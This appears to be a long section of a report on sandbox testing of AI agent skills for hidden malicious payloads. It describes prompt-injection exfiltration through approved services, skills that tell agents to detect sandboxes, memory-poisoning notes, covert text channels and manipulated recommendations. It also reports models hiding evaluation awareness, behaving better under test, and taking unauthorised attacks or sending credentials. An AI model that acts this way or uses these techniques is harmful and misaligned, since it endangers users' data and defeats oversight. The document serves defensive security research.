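Malware researchers have found a way to bypass many conditions without meeting them. *X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that changes which path a program takes after it tests a condition. The tool runs the program once, with random values in place of any missing input. It then reruns the program many times, reversing the outcome of one or two tests to find out what lies on the other path. A program forced onto another path would often crash by using memory it never set up, so the tool supplies that memory as needed. It also skips commands that tell the program to sleep.

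One of the ten malware samples in the study was a password stealer. In Anubis, a public analysis sandbox, it read some settings and files but did nothing that looked malicious. It had looked for Firefox and for passwords stored by Internet Explorer, and stopped when it didn't find them. X-Force covered the whole program in 30 runs and exposed code that collected the passwords from both browsers and uploaded them to a server.

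Another sample received its commands from a server that had since gone offline. In 800 runs over about five hours, X-Force found commands missing from an earlier team's report, including one that deleted every file on the disk. Peng and colleagues suspect that the server sent only some of its commands while the earlier team was watching.

Forced execution has its own limits. X-Force can take a path that no real input would lead to, so a finding may describe something the program never does. It cannot try every path, and on ordinary benchmark programs it ran 473 times slower than the monitoring framework it is built on. It also cannot decrypt a payload encrypted for one victim's machine, because a random value in place of the key would produce only garbage.

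The method carries over most directly to a skill's scripts, which have explicit branches. X-Force works on compiled programs, so somebody would have to build an equivalent for languages such as Python. Written instructions have no branch to reverse, but the tester can edit them, for example by deleting "if the user works for a bank" from the weather skill and running it again. Ji and colleagues propose a force-execution agent that would bypass such conditions without editing the text. Findings from either method need to be confirmed under the real condition.

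### Recognising the sandbox

Some malware looks for signs that it is being tested and runs only if it finds none. Kirat and colleagues built BareCloud to detect such malware. It ran each sample in three analysis sandboxes, which used different kinds of simulated or virtual machine, and on a real computer with no monitoring software. After each run on the real computer, BareCloud compared the disk with a clean copy and examined network traffic recorded from outside the machine. It then scored how much the sample's behaviour differed across the four systems and classed the sample as evasive if the score passed a threshold.

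Of 110,005 samples collected over four months from July 2013, BareCloud classed 5,835 as evasive. Of these, 2,530 made lasting changes on the real computer but not in any of the three sandboxes. Ether, a sandbox designed to be undetectable, recorded no lasting activity from 78% of the evasive samples. Many of them detected its imitation hardware, and some detected the slowdown caused by monitoring.

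The true number of evasive samples could be well above or well below 5,835. The researchers chose a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and at that setting BareCloud found only 40% of the evasive samples in a hand-checked test set. It wrongly flagged none of the 119 other samples in that set, but the false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.5%, which would mean about 2,700 false alarms in the large collection.

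Real hardware probably matters less for testing skills. Many agents normally run in containers or rented virtual machines, so a payload that avoided those would also miss many of its intended targets. The contents of a skill sandbox are more likely to reveal that it is a test. Kirat and colleagues put saved logins, browser history and documents on their machines to trigger behaviour that a bare system would not. They also warn that malware can wait for signs of a person using the machine, which are hard to imitate.

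Comparing environments is useful for skills too. BareCloud ran each sample once per system, but a tester of skills needs several runs in each environment because an agent's behaviour normally varies between runs. The comparison also works only if the payload activates in at least one environment. If it detects that every environment is a test, the records match and the skill looks clean.

To stay hidden, BareCloud recorded from outside the machine, so it captured only disk and network activity. Recording from outside loses less detail when the test subject is an agent. The model usually runs on another company's servers, so a relay outside the sandbox can record the agent's whole conversation with it.

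Attackers can also study a sandbox in advance. According to Kirat and colleagues, malware writers can upload programs to a public analysis service to collect its identifying details, and because samples are shared, the programs may also reach private sandboxes. A publisher could likewise submit a harmless skill to a marketplace to learn about its sandbox. Changing the machine's names, addresses and accounts for every run makes such details useless. Real hardware is generally the hardest environment to recognise, but these changes are harder to make on it than on virtual machines, where they are easy.

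Ji and colleagues point out that a skill can instruct the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox and act accordingly. Ordinary malware lacks this option and has to check for signs that its author knew about, whereas a model can draw on anything it has read, including file names, dates and the wording of the user's request. The skill's text can also persuade the agent to stop, postpone the harmful step or carry out a harmless version. But asking about the sandbox is itself evidence against the skill, because a weather skill, for example, doesn't need to know whether the machine is real. An author can disguise the question, for instance as an instruction to use "demo mode" where no real account exists.

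### When the test agent suspects a test

The test agent may suspect that it is being tested even if the skill never mentions testing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns of a weakening in several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model. In 96% of runs of one AISI alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work.

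Given the 96% figure, a tester can't assume the agent takes the sandbox for a user's machine. But a model can consider that it might be in a test and still carry on as usual, so the figure doesn't make 96% of sandbox tests worthless. The evaluation also examined the model's own conduct, which makes it look less like everyday work than a question about the weather in Oslo does.

Reading the transcript is a poor way to check whether a model has detected a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

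Several results suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating on a task from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

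If a payload's firing rate fell similarly, from 34% to 7%, a tester would need 42 runs instead of 8 to have a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once.

Suspecting a test can also make an agent more willing to carry out an attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied Mythos 5 after it had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and attacked them. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A test agent that reasons like this might carry out a payload that it would refuse on a user's machine. The tester would then overestimate the danger to users but would still find the payload.

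None of these studies measured whether awareness of testing changes how often a model obeys a malicious skill. Developers publish little about how much this awareness changes even a model's own conduct. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic did little to estimate how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

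A tester can measure the effect directly by running known malicious skills in two versions of the sandbox, one with obvious signs of a test and one made as realistic as possible. If the payloads fire equally often in both, the agent's suspicions probably matter little for skills of that kind. If they fire less often in the obvious version, the tester should improve the realism or choose a test agent that reacts less to those signs. Fable 5.1's small change suggests that an older model may sometimes be better. But the comparison can't detect suspicion that persists in the realistic version, because the agent would then hold back in both.

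### Attacks spread over several sessions

An agent with long-term memory saves notes and loads them into its context in later sessions. A payload can use those notes to split an attack across sessions. The weather skill could first have the agent save a note that every forecast requires a "backup" of the cloud key file to an outside address. Days later, the agent would read the note, treat it as its own and upload the file. There is little evidence on how common such skills are, though Liu and colleagues classified about eight of the unconfirmed candidates they reviewed as this type.

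Repeating a single-session test won't expose such an attack, because resetting the sandbox between runs deletes the saved note. The tester has to run several sessions in a row and keep the agent's memory between them. Removing the skill after the first session helps identify the cause. If the agent then uploads the key when asked for a forecast, and an agent that never had the skill does not, the cause must be something the skill left behind. The tester should also run a second series with the skill still installed, in case the later step depends on its files.

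Testing chains of sessions multiplies the number of runs. Five possible requests in each of three sessions make 5^3 = 125 chains, or 375 runs if each chain is run from the start. If the tester saves the sandbox after every session, chains that begin with the same requests can share those runs, which reduces the total to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155. At 1.7 cents per run, that costs about $2.60 per skill, but the test would still miss an attack that needs a fourth session.

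Examining what the first session left behind takes less work. The tester compares the agent's memory, settings and scheduled jobs before and after the session, and looks for saved instructions that the user's request doesn't explain. For example, a weather skill may reasonably save the user's home city, but not a rule about copying keys. This check can miss a saved note that looks harmless on its own, such as a count of past forecasts that a script in the skill reads before it acts.

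### Changes after approval

A test covers the files that the tester ran, but the author can replace them later. A content hash, which is a short string computed from the files, makes such a change detectable because changing even one character produces a different string. The marketplace records the hash of the tested version, and the agent doesn't load files that don't match it. Ji and colleagues recommend checking the hash before every run, because a packed skill can match at installation and then unpack new instructions. The hash doesn't protect against harmful content that was already in the tested files and that the test missed.

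Each update needs a new test and a new hash. Running the old and new versions on the same requests lets the tester focus on what changed. Updates from publishers with a good record should be tested too, because an attacker can release clean versions first to build trust.

If SKILL.md tells the agent to read the latest instructions from a web page, the author can change the page without changing the hash. Regular re-testing limits the time for which users are exposed. Suppose the page turns malicious at a random moment, the tester re-tests every T days, and each test has an independent chance d of detecting the attack. The average exposure is then

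T × (1/d − 1/2) days.

With monthly tests and the 87.6% detection rate that SkillDetonate achieved on real malicious skills, the average delay before detection would be about 19 days. Weekly tests would reduce it to about four and a half days. Testing all 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' survey once a month would cost about $20,000 a year with a cheap model, excluding the cost of reviewing alarms.

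Re-testing fails if the server gives the tester a clean page and users a malicious one. The server may recognise the tester's network address, or serve the malicious page to a random one in a hundred visitors. Using ordinary-looking addresses makes the tester harder to recognise, but doesn't help against random selection.

A firmer remedy is to freeze the remote content too. The tester saves a copy of the page during the test, and every user's agent reads that copy instead of the live page. Instructions and code can usually stay frozen until the next approved version, but some content, such as a weather forecast, is useless when old. Any live text can contain an injection, so skills that depend on it need limits on the working agent as well as approval before installation.

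### Why no test can catch everything

Each of these remedies leaves some attacks undetected, and no better procedure could remove every gap. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved this for viruses, which are programs that infect other programs. Suppose a procedure D could correctly classify every program as a virus or not. An attacker could write a program P that runs D on P itself, then infects other programs if D returns "not a virus" and infects nothing if D returns "virus". D would be wrong about P in both cases, so D cannot exist, and computer scientists call the problem undecidable.

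The argument also holds if we replace "infects other programs" with "steals a credential", and it applies to skills because a skill can contain any program as a script. In a review of such results, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list the detection of trigger-dependent behaviour as an undecidable problem. A perfect verdict is no easier for written instructions, because their effect also depends on the model that reads them.

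Cohen's proof rules out a procedure that always answers and is never wrong. It sets no limit on how many published malicious skills a detector can catch, so it is compatible with SkillDetonate's 87.6%. A tester can also ask a narrower question, such as whether a script sends the decoy key within 15 minutes from a given starting state. If the script uses no randomness or outside input, running it answers that question. A detector can also give a third answer, such as SkillSentry's "unresolved", which is not an error whatever P goes on to do. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly argues that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that detection should aim to work well in practice.

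P also needs access to D. Keeping the sandbox's software private makes a literal version of P difficult to write, but an attacker can still submit a skill, read the verdict and revise the skill, as the researchers who tested SandyClaw did. A marketplace can slow this down by limiting how often new publishers may resubmit and by giving them less detail about each verdict, but honest authors then find it harder to learn why their skill failed.

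## Attacks whose effects the monitors do not recognise

Sometimes an attack runs in the sandbox and the monitors record everything it does, but the tester still finds nothing wrong. The agent may have contacted an approved service, written an ordinary sentence or recommended a product, none of which breaks a rule. More runs won't help, because the attack is already in the record. To recognise it, the tester needs facts that aren't in the record, such as who owns an account or what the user agreed to.

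### Theft through a permitted service

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can reach only approved internet addresses. These include Anthropic's own servers, which the agent needs to work. Two days after a preview of the product went live, PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions in a document could make the agent upload a user's confidential files to those servers, into an account the attacker controlled. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* adds that, according to PromptArmor, another researcher had already reported the underlying flaw in Anthropic's chat product. Anthropic concedes in *How we contain Claude across products* that "the sandbox worked perfectly" while the data left.

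A sandbox record of this theft would contain a read of the user's files, which the task required, and an upload to an approved address. A rule that checks for unapproved destinations would not flag the upload. Most testing sandboxes have the same gap, because they allow traffic to the model's provider.

To recognise this attack, a monitor would need to know whose account received the files. Anthropic's fix was a relay that lets a request through only if it carries the access token issued for the current session. The relay has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. The company now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there. A tester's list of approved addresses should therefore also name the account and the permitted operations. For the weather skill, it would allow model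 requests made with the sandbox's own key and flag file uploads and any request made with a different key.

Anthropic also warns that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to steal data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. That is a fair description of a working system, but a tester can see more if the sandbox contains decoys and a decrypting proxy. The record then shows which file went into the upload, and the tester can ask whether the task needed it.

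*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem on shared supercomputers, where a hijacked agent can hide stolen data in its encrypted traffic to the model provider. The paper's system, AEGIS, checks the agent's behaviour against a profile of the files, tools, addresses and amounts of data that the job requires, without reading the messages. AEGIS detected all four of the researchers' attacks, while a filter for sensitive data and a strict sandbox each detected two. But each of AEGIS's specialised checks was responsible for catching exactly one attack, so the test mostly shows that the researchers had a check for every attack they built. AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 7%.

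Limits on how much data an agent can send also protect documents better than credentials. In the tests on real hardware, the agent had typically sent 50 to 519 bytes before AEGIS detected the attack, and many keys are shorter than 50 characters.

Another approach is to check whether each outgoing message fits the user's request. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* describes a proposal from the security company Lasso, which had extracted access keys from NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandbox for OpenClaw. NVIDIA replied that the sandbox had behaved as configured. The proposed check first blocks data from credential files if it is going to an unknown server. In unclear cases, a small model decides whether the outgoing message matches the user's request. It sees only those two texts, so the agent's reasoning can't mislead it. The article gives no error rates, and the first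 step wouldn't have stopped the Cowork theft, because the data went to a known server. A tester could apply the second step to the record of a finished run, where speed doesn't matter.

### Adding up small leaks

A payload can also release a secret over a long conversation, in pieces too short to recognise. Each reply looks acceptable on its own, so a monitor that checks one reply at a time finds no violation. Detecting the leak requires evidence from the conversation as a whole.

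Chauhan and Revankar built a monitor called NIMBUS that keeps a running total of estimated leakage. It measures leakage in bits, where one bit is enough information to halve the number of possibilities. After each reply, a small neural network compares the reply and the conversation so far with 17 candidate secrets, of which one is real and 16 are substitutes. It then gives the probability p that the real one belongs with this reply. The estimated leakage for the turn is

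log₂(17 × p).

If the reply reveals nothing, the network performs at chance, so p is 1/17 and the estimate is 0 bits. If the reply raises p to 1, the estimate is log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. That is the maximum for a single turn, even if the agent outputs the entire key. Chauhan and Revankar rely on their other monitors, such as the search for decoys, to catch a leak that large.

NIMBUS adds up the estimates and compares the total with a budget, which was 10 bits in the main test. It removes suspicious parts of a reply when the total reaches 9 bits and blocks the reply at 10. Two turns can contribute at most 8.2 bits, so it cannot do either before the third turn.

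The researchers tested NIMBUS on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight turns that leaked a little. It detected 90% of the conversations, typically around the ninth turn. Llama Guard, a safety filter that examined each turn separately, detected 12%, and a search for decoys detected 6%. With only 50 conversations, a result of 90% is compatible with a true rate between about 78% and 97%, and the researchers tested only attacks of their own.

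NIMBUS didn't wrongly block anything, but all 50 conversations contained attacks, so the test doesn't show whether it would block a long harmless one. It might, because small errors also add up. If the network overestimated leakage by half a bit per turn, a harmless conversation would exhaust the budget in 20 turns.

Staying within the budget also doesn't guarantee that little has leaked, because the method estimates a lower bound and the true leakage may be higher. For example, if a key consists of random characters from a set of 64, each character carries 6 bits. A payload that reveals one character per turn leaks 18 bits in three turns, but NIMBUS can count at most 12.3. A guarantee would need an upper bound, which Chauhan and Revankar say they don't have.

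The conversations that NIMBUS missed leaked mostly near the start and ended before the total reached the threshold. The total also resets to zero when a new conversation begins, and NIMBUS, like the prototype, does not cover tool calls. A tester can fix the last two problems by keeping one total across a series of sessions and including tool calls.

Slow leakage may be uncommon when nobody plans it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examined 970 runs in which several agents exchanged messages. In the channels it calls behavioural, 311 secrets came out for the first time, 60.5% of them in the first few turns, with no sign of steady accumulation. Turns that asked an agent to confirm something revealed a protected value 25.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn, which is a reason to include such a question in the test. These results are weaker evidence about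 a payload whose author has deliberately spread the leak out.

### Secrets hidden in ordinary text

Data can also be hidden inside a message that reads normally. The record shows a permitted message to a permitted recipient, and a search for the secret finds nothing. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) traces this to the computer scientist Butler Lampson's "confinement problem", which is how to stop a program from signalling through channels not designed for communication. Some methods of hiding data in text are provably undetectable by statistical tests. Even an agent restricted to one fixed message can signal one bit by choosing whether to send it.

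Metere therefore tries to limit how much hidden data a message can carry, rather than detect whether it carries any. His system rewrites outgoing messages to destroy common hiding places. It also gives each destination an allowance of suspicious data that refills over time, and delays or cancels messages once the allowance runs out. The system deliberately overestimates how much suspicious data a message contains, so a harmless attachment or a randomly generated order number can use up the allowance. In Metere's tests, it reduced the capacity of 14 of 15 hiding methods to zero and limited the capacity of the other. He wrote those tests for his own company's product, and an attacker could use a method that isn't among the 15.

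The rate matters because a key is useless until the thief has nearly all of it. At one bit per message, a 40-character key of the kind described above would take 240 messages to steal. Limiting capacity can therefore protect a working agent quite well, but it doesn't help a tester determine whether a skill is malicious. Changing the planted key between runs is a better test for that, though detecting a faint or randomised signal may take too many runs to be affordable.

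### Advice that does harm later

Some payloads change what the agent recommends and cause harm only when a person acts on the recommendation. For example, the skills built for *Trust Me, Import This* steer a coding agent towards the attacker's software package, which endangers the user only once somebody installs it. The record of such a run shows an ordinary question and a helpful answer. No secret has moved and no file has changed, so rules about data and system changes have nothing to match.

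Companies already do this. Microsoft's security researchers found dozens using "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages to put hidden instructions into the memory of people's AI assistants, according to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*. The instructions skewed the assistants' later recommendations.

Detectors often find biased advice but don't classify it as an attack. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines why six detectors that read skills without running them missed attacks. Skill Vetter identified the harmful content in 151 of its 177 misses but still let the skill through. In one case, it found instructions to favour a particular vendor when evaluating products and classified them as dishonest output, not a system compromise. AI-Infra-Guard found instructions to bias company valuations and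 dismissed them as a compliance matter. A model that judges sandbox records could make the same mistake unless its instructions define manipulated advice as harm.

Control runs without the skill can show whether it is influencing the agent's suggestions. If the agent suggests an obscure package in nine of ten runs with the skill and in none without it, the skill is almost certainly the cause. That doesn't prove bad intent, because a company's skill may openly recommend the company's own software. The tester should then check who publishes the package and how old it is, install it in the sandbox and record what it does. Harmless behaviour during installation is only weak evidence that the package is safe, because an attacker can add harmful code later.

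Advice about investments or medicine is harder to test because there is nothing to install. An expert has to judge whether the answer is wrong. A biased answer may be defensible on its own, and the bias may show only when runs are compared.

### Harm that needs real data, permissions or other agents

A payload can also run in full in the sandbox and do no harm because the sandbox contains nothing it could harm. Suppose a skill summarises every document the user can open and posts the result to a team channel. In a sandbox with three fake documents and no colleagues, the skill's behaviour matches its description. In a company where the user can open salary files, the same steps show everyone's pay to the whole team.

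Posting summaries is the skill's purpose, so it breaks no rule by doing so. It would help to copy the company's permissions into the sandbox, with invented people and contents so that the real documents need not be moved, and to record who can read each document and who can read the channel. If anyone in the channel cannot read the original document, the skill has widened access to the information.

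Other skills can supply a missing part too. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built test cases in which each skill stays within its own limits. For example, one might only find files and another only publish reports. The skills caused almost no harm when tested alone, but together they led to a harmful change in as many as 33.6% of trials. In other cases, one skill's favourable security review persuaded the agent to make a harmful installation in more than 80% of trials with most models. In a third group, advice that a request looked well documented raised the agent's approval rate for risky requests from 15.7% to 27.0%. The researchers chose combinations that could go wrong, so these figures don't measure how often real collections of skills go wrong.

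*Runaway Reaction* (2026) formalises the argument. Every skill in a safe combination is safe, but safe skills can form an unsafe combination, because together they can allow sequences of actions that none of them allows alone. Testing skills one at a time never produces those sequences.

Testing every combination is impractical for a marketplace. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) formed 211,575 pairs from 651 skills that had each passed an individual check. At 1.7 cents a run, testing each pair once would cost about $3,600. Doing the same for the 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' survey would cost about $82 million, and groups of three would add to that. A user with 12 skills has only 66 pairs, which would cost about $1.10 to test, so it makes more sense to test combinations where people install them.

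Separate agents can divide an attack in the same way. In one of the four AEGIS attacks, one agent left data in a shared folder and another sent it out. Each agent's record looked plausible, but AEGIS found the link by matching one agent's writes with the other's reads. A sandbox with a single agent would show only a file saved to a shared folder.

### A backup or a theft

In all these cases, the record shows what was done but not whether anyone permitted it. A skill that copies a folder to online storage every night is making a backup if the user asked for that and owns the storage, but it is stealing data if the account belongs to a stranger and the user knew nothing about it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its context, not on the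 data or the recipient alone.

No monitor can give different verdicts on two identical records. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) makes this point about office use of chatbots, where productive work and deliberate theft "share the same interface and transport path". In 2023, for instance, Samsung employees pasted the company's source code into ChatGPT while trying to do their jobs.

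*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested whether classifiers can tell from the text whether an action is permitted. It used pairs of emails that differed in only one clause, and whether sending was appropriate depended on the user's instructions to the agent. One classifier, Prompt Guard 2, did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59. This is unsurprising, because the email alone did not show what the user had delegated.

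Monitors can also miss an attack contained in the user's own request. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A monitor that treats the user's request as permission would have approved the transfer. A sandbox test would probably have exposed this prompt, since the tester knows that a stranger wrote it and that the outside address isn't approved.

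SkillSentry's dual-use review checks whether the advertised task requires the effect. This works only if the advertised task accurately describes what the user wants. An attacker can advertise a backup service, provide one, and keep a copy of the files. The tester then needs evidence from outside the sandbox run, such as who owns the storage and what the user saw before agreeing.

### What stricter rules block by mistake

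A tester can respond to these attacks by allowing fewer destinations, by holding skills to their declared purposes or by asking people to decide. Each response would stop some of the thefts described above, and each burdens honest users in a different way.

Stricter destination rules mainly block legitimate services. *When Safe Skills Collide* found signs of outgoing network access in 70.5% of 1,520 skills, although its search also counted skills that only mentioned such access. Yang and colleagues traced 36% of the findings behind false alarms to credentials or local data, and 47% of those involved normal use of a service. One detector blocked a phone-call skill because the skill sent its key to the company that issued it. Limiting uploads to the user's own account would have stopped the Cowork theft, but it would also stop an accountant from uploading a report to a client's account.

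Requiring skills to match their declarations mainly punishes careless authors. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) found at least one mismatch between declaration and behaviour in 80% of the 49,943 skills that Unit 42's tool examined, and their classifier attributed 81% of the mismatches to oversight. A marketplace that rejected every skill with a mismatch would lose most of its skills. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed a mismatch in only 9.4% of 4,556 skills that contain code. It counted the whole of SKILL.md as the declaration and accepted code that was just more detailed than the text, whereas Wu and colleagues compared each skill's metadata with both its code and its instructions. The looser standard is far more practical, but He and colleagues' tool still wrongly flagged 74 skills, and the mismatches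 it found correctly were not necessarily malicious.

Detection improves when a model weighs the purpose instead of enforcing a strict match. Yang and colleagues rewrote Skill Vetter's instructions after studying its errors, partly so that it would consider whether a sensitive operation serves the skill's function. On one set of skills reserved for testing, false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from an average of 66 to 9, and missed attacks fell from 11 to 6.

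When human reviewers are tired, they wrongly block few actions because they block few actions of any kind. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests. Hyrax reports a later Anthropic study in which testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. One reason may be that reviewers often don't notice when their attention lapses, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in the people it studied. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the classifier also made mistakes, wrongly blocking 0.4% of real actions and missing 17% of those in which the agent had overstepped its task.

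Specialists reviewing a finished record have more time, but they can also disagree about intent. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. They agreed that 95 were malicious, classed 34 as harmless, and excluded the rest as risky or of uncertain intent. If they are right, the malicious share of the two registries falls from 0.16% to about 0.10%. Reviewers should therefore record the facts behind a verdict, especially who owned the receiving account and what the skill had told the user, so that someone with a different standard can re-judge the case.
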